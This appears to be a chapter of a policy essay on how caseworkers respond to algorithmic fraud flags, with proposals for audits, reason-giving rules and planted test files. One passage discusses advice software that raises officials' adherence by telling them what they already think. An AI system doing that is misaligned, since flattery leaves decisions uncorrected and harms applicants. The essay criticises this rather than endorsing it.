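Officials need to know when the software is withholding advice. In Nadia's city, an empty screen means a score below the threshold. If the city began hiding some flags without telling anyone, Tom would assume the empty screen meant a low score and might accept a forged nursery contract. The software could display "no advice on this file" when it withholds advice.

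### Adjusting advice to how people will respond

Software could also change its recommendations to allow for the ones people will ignore. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who makes a series of decisions and sometimes returns to old habits:

what happens = *θ* × the advice + (1 − *θ*) × usual practice

If a person follows the advice at each step with probability *θ*, even rare departures (*θ* close to 1) can provably lead to worse results than either the algorithm or the old practice would have produced alone.

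Suppose the software advises Tom to pay doubtful claims at once and check the applicant's documents a month later. Doing both is worth 60 points to the city, while his usual practice of waiting until the documents are complete is worth 50. If he pays and then forgets the check, overpayments build up and the result is worth only 20. If *θ* is the probability that he does the check after paying, the expected value of paying first is 60*θ* + 20(1 − *θ*), which exceeds 50 only if *θ* is above 75 percent. If *θ* is lower than that, the software should recommend his usual practice, even though the other plan would be worth more if he carried out both steps.

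Grand-Clément and Pauphilet test their approach in simulations, not with officials. They also describe a trial in the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where software recommends boxes for orders. Researchers changed the recommendations that workers were likely to overrule, which cut overruling by 19.3 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent. The workers often had information that the software lacked, such as which items would fold.

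This approach could go badly wrong when officials adhere selectively. An easy way to get officials to follow more advice is to tell them what they already think. Their adherence rate would rise, but their decisions would stay the same and the software would no longer correct anything.

The city could instead try to offset Tom's bias. In the last section's example, he followed 98 percent of the flags on applicants with foreign surnames and 62 percent of those on applicants with local ones. The software could raise its threshold for foreign surnames so that fewer of those flags reached him. But the city would then be treating applicants differently by ethnic origin, which is hard to defend in law, and it would be hiding Tom's conduct instead of dealing with it. The change might also fail, because the remaining flags on foreign surnames would be more reliable, giving Tom a good reason to trust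 them more.

### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

Many systems make it harder to reject advice than to accept it. Kentucky judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, and screeners in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval only to override the mandatory flag.

Reports in 2024 described a similar imbalance at Britain's Home Office, which uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases staff should act on next and how. Officials reportedly had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but could accept one without explanation.

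The second half of this claim has some support. In a statement published by Privacy International, a campaign group that complained to the regulator about the tool, solicitors for affected migrants say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. The first half, that officials must explain rejections, is harder to confirm. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on a freedom of information request, the Home Office told the regulator that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that nothing happens after an acceptance until someone enters the action in the main casework system. This does not settle whether staff must explain rejections, because an employer can sincerely encourage staff to reject bad advice and still give them a form that makes rejection more work.

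The ICO let the Home Office keep parts of the user guides secret, so outsiders can't easily settle the question. The tool was still on the list of current trials and deployments in October 2026, when Chiusi (2026) called it opaque in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group.

Requiring officials to give reasons only when they reject algorithmic advice encourages deference, and it can also encourage selective adherence. Suppose Tom doubts 100 flags a year, and explaining a rejection takes ten minutes. He mildly doubts 60 of them because something in the file doesn't fit, and strongly doubts 40 because the applicant has a local surname and seems honest to him. On a busy day he takes the ten minutes only when his doubt is strong, so he rejects flags he doubts out of prejudice and accepts those he doubts because of the evidence.

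Requiring reasons for both decisions removes this imbalance but takes more time. If Tom upholds 900 flags a year and spends three minutes explaining each one, these explanations take 45 hours. The city could cut this to 4.5 hours by asking him to explain a random tenth of these decisions. It would choose them after he has decided, so that he has to be ready to explain any of them.

The wording of the form probably matters more than its length. Kentucky judges could write just "flight risk", and Tom could write "high risk of error" on every file he refuses. A better form would ask him to name a document, apart from the flag, that supports his decision, and to estimate how often an honest applicant's file would contain similar evidence. The estimate addresses the habit Nickerson describes of considering only how well the evidence fits one's own suspicion. Tom would have to notice that half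 of honest applicants have a payslip like Nadia's. This is an inference from the psychology and needs a trial with officials.

### Accountability announced in advance

People may think more carefully if they know before they decide that they will have to justify the decision. Psychologists call this pre-decisional accountability. The timing matters because people who learn of the requirement afterwards can only defend what they have already done.

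The aviation experiments gave mixed results. In the German survey of public administrators and citizens, telling people they would have to justify their choices to an imaginary manager did not reduce discrimination, but the survey involved no advice.

Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed the most direct test, a repeat of their teacher-dismissal experiment in which they made randomly chosen participants accountable in advance. It's still unknown whether this reduced selective adherence.

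Even a well-run version would need a very large sample to answer the question. Among citizens in study 2, the dismissal rate was 12.3 percent for the Moroccan-Dutch name and 8.6 percent for the other name, a gap of only 3.7 percentage points. Suppose accountability closed that gap completely by lowering the higher rate to 8.6 percent. To detect this change, the standard sample-size formula, extended to four groups, gives about 2,000 people in each, or 8,000 in all. Study 2 had 904 participants, so a null result from a sample of that size would be very weak evidence that accountability does not reduce the gap.

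It also matters to whom officials must justify their decisions. Approaching elections made bail judges follow more recommendations to detain people, with little benefit to public safety. A caseworker whose manager worries mainly about fraud will find it easy to justify a refusal, especially if the software supports it. Caseworkers should have to explain to someone with no stake in the outcome how they reached their decisions.

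### Audits of overrides and feedback on outcomes

After officials decide cases, a public body can check whether they corrected the software's mistakes equally often for each group. A separate team would re-examine a random sample of flagged files, including those where the official rejected the flag, without seeing the official's decision. This check targets selective adherence more directly than any measure taken before the decision. It would also reveal automation bias by showing how many wrong flags officials upheld in both groups.

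According to the ICO notice, the Home Office told the requester that it checks IPIC every year using random samples of data from its rules. As described, these checks test the tool but not how staff respond to it, which an audit for selective adherence has to test.

Reviewers could game a badly chosen target. Tom currently overrides 2 of 100 flags on foreign surnames and 38 of 100 on local ones. If the city told him to override the same share for both groups, he could comply most easily by rejecting another 36 flags on foreign surnames without reading the files. Only 4 of the 98 flags he had upheld were wrong, so he would probably correct one or two mistakes and pay about 34 inaccurate claims. The city should instead compare how often he upholds wrong flags and how often he upholds right ones, because he can improve those rates only by reading the files.

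Staff also need to learn how their decisions turned out. A caseworker may hear about an honest applicant she refused if the applicant appeals, but she may never find out that she paid an inaccurate claim. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) in which a decision-maker sees results only when she acts, as when a doctor learns whether a growth was cancerous only if she orders a biopsy. Even a rational decision-maker may then never learn how good the machine is, and may keep overruling it indefinitely. Tom could likewise spend years rejecting correct flags on claimants with local surnames, sure that he can tell who is honest.

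Experience alone doesn't seem to teach people to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine, participants had not learned to do so even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Feedback on single cases could do harm, as when one violent arrest made bail judges stricter with other, low-risk defendants. Tom would learn more from a summary every few months, because many mistakes are harder to explain away than one. The summary might show that 12 of the 40 applicants with foreign surnames whom he refused turned out to be honest, compared with 3 of the 40 with local surnames.

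### Planted test cases

Audits that use real files are slow. If one flag in 20 is wrong, an office needs about 1,600 flags per group to find 80 wrong ones in each of two groups, and someone has to re-examine all 3,200 files to identify them. The office could instead write fictional applications, attach flags it knows to be right or wrong, and mix them into the normal workload. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them.

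Suppose staff accept 20 percent of the wrong flags on applicants with local surnames and 40 percent of those on applicants with foreign surnames. With the usual 5 percent threshold and 80 percent power, the number of planted files needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

or roughly 80, which makes 160 in all. If each takes 20 minutes to review, the audit uses about 53 hours of staff time, plus the time to write the files. To make the groups comparable, the office can use each file twice, once with a local surname and once with a foreign one, and give the two versions to different caseworkers.

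At 80 percent power, an office with a gap this large would still pass one audit in five. A smaller gap is much harder to find, so a clean result from 160 files rules out only serious problems.

The office also has to plant some correct flags, because otherwise staff could get a perfect score by rejecting every flag. Planting 80 correct flags per group would bring the total to 320.

These files would show whether staff let more mistakes through for one group, but not whether the flags caused this, because staff might refuse the same people without any flag. The teacher-dismissal experiments had the same weakness. The office could test this by planting some of the same files without flags. If staff would wrongly refuse 10 percent of each group without a flag, the flag adds 10 percentage points for local surnames and 30 for foreign ones. Detecting that difference takes about 114 files in each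 of four groups (local or foreign surname, with or without a flag), or roughly 455 in total.

Staff will try to spot the planted files, perhaps by noticing that an applicant has no record in any other database. If they recognize a quarter of the files and handle those correctly, the error rates of 40 and 20 percent fall to 30 and 15 percent, and the office needs about 118 files per group instead of 80. Managers can also cheat by planting mistakes so obvious that everyone catches them. An outside body could write the files and first test them on reviewers who see neither the flags nor the names. If almost all these reviewers decide correctly, the files are too easy.

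Planted cases deceive the people who review them. The city can reduce the deception by telling staff and their unions that it plants test files and why, without revealing which files they are. That announcement might make staff more careful with every file, but it would also make the audit a less accurate measure of how they behaved before.

The city should also never put a deliberately wrong flag on a real applicant's file, because a caseworker might act on it before anyone could step in. Fictional files avoid this risk, but they take up time that staff would otherwise spend on people waiting for their benefit. The city must also remove the fictional files from its records before it retrains the software, so that the next version doesn't learn from them.

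The hardest question is whether managers may use the results against individuals. If 20 caseworkers share the 160 files with wrong flags, Tom sees four with foreign surnames and four with local surnames. He might accept two wrong flags in the first group and one in the second by chance, so the city can't fairly discipline him on that basis. Testing him alone would take all 160 files. If the city also planted 160 correctly flagged files and 160 unflagged ones, the test would take about four and a half years at two files a week.
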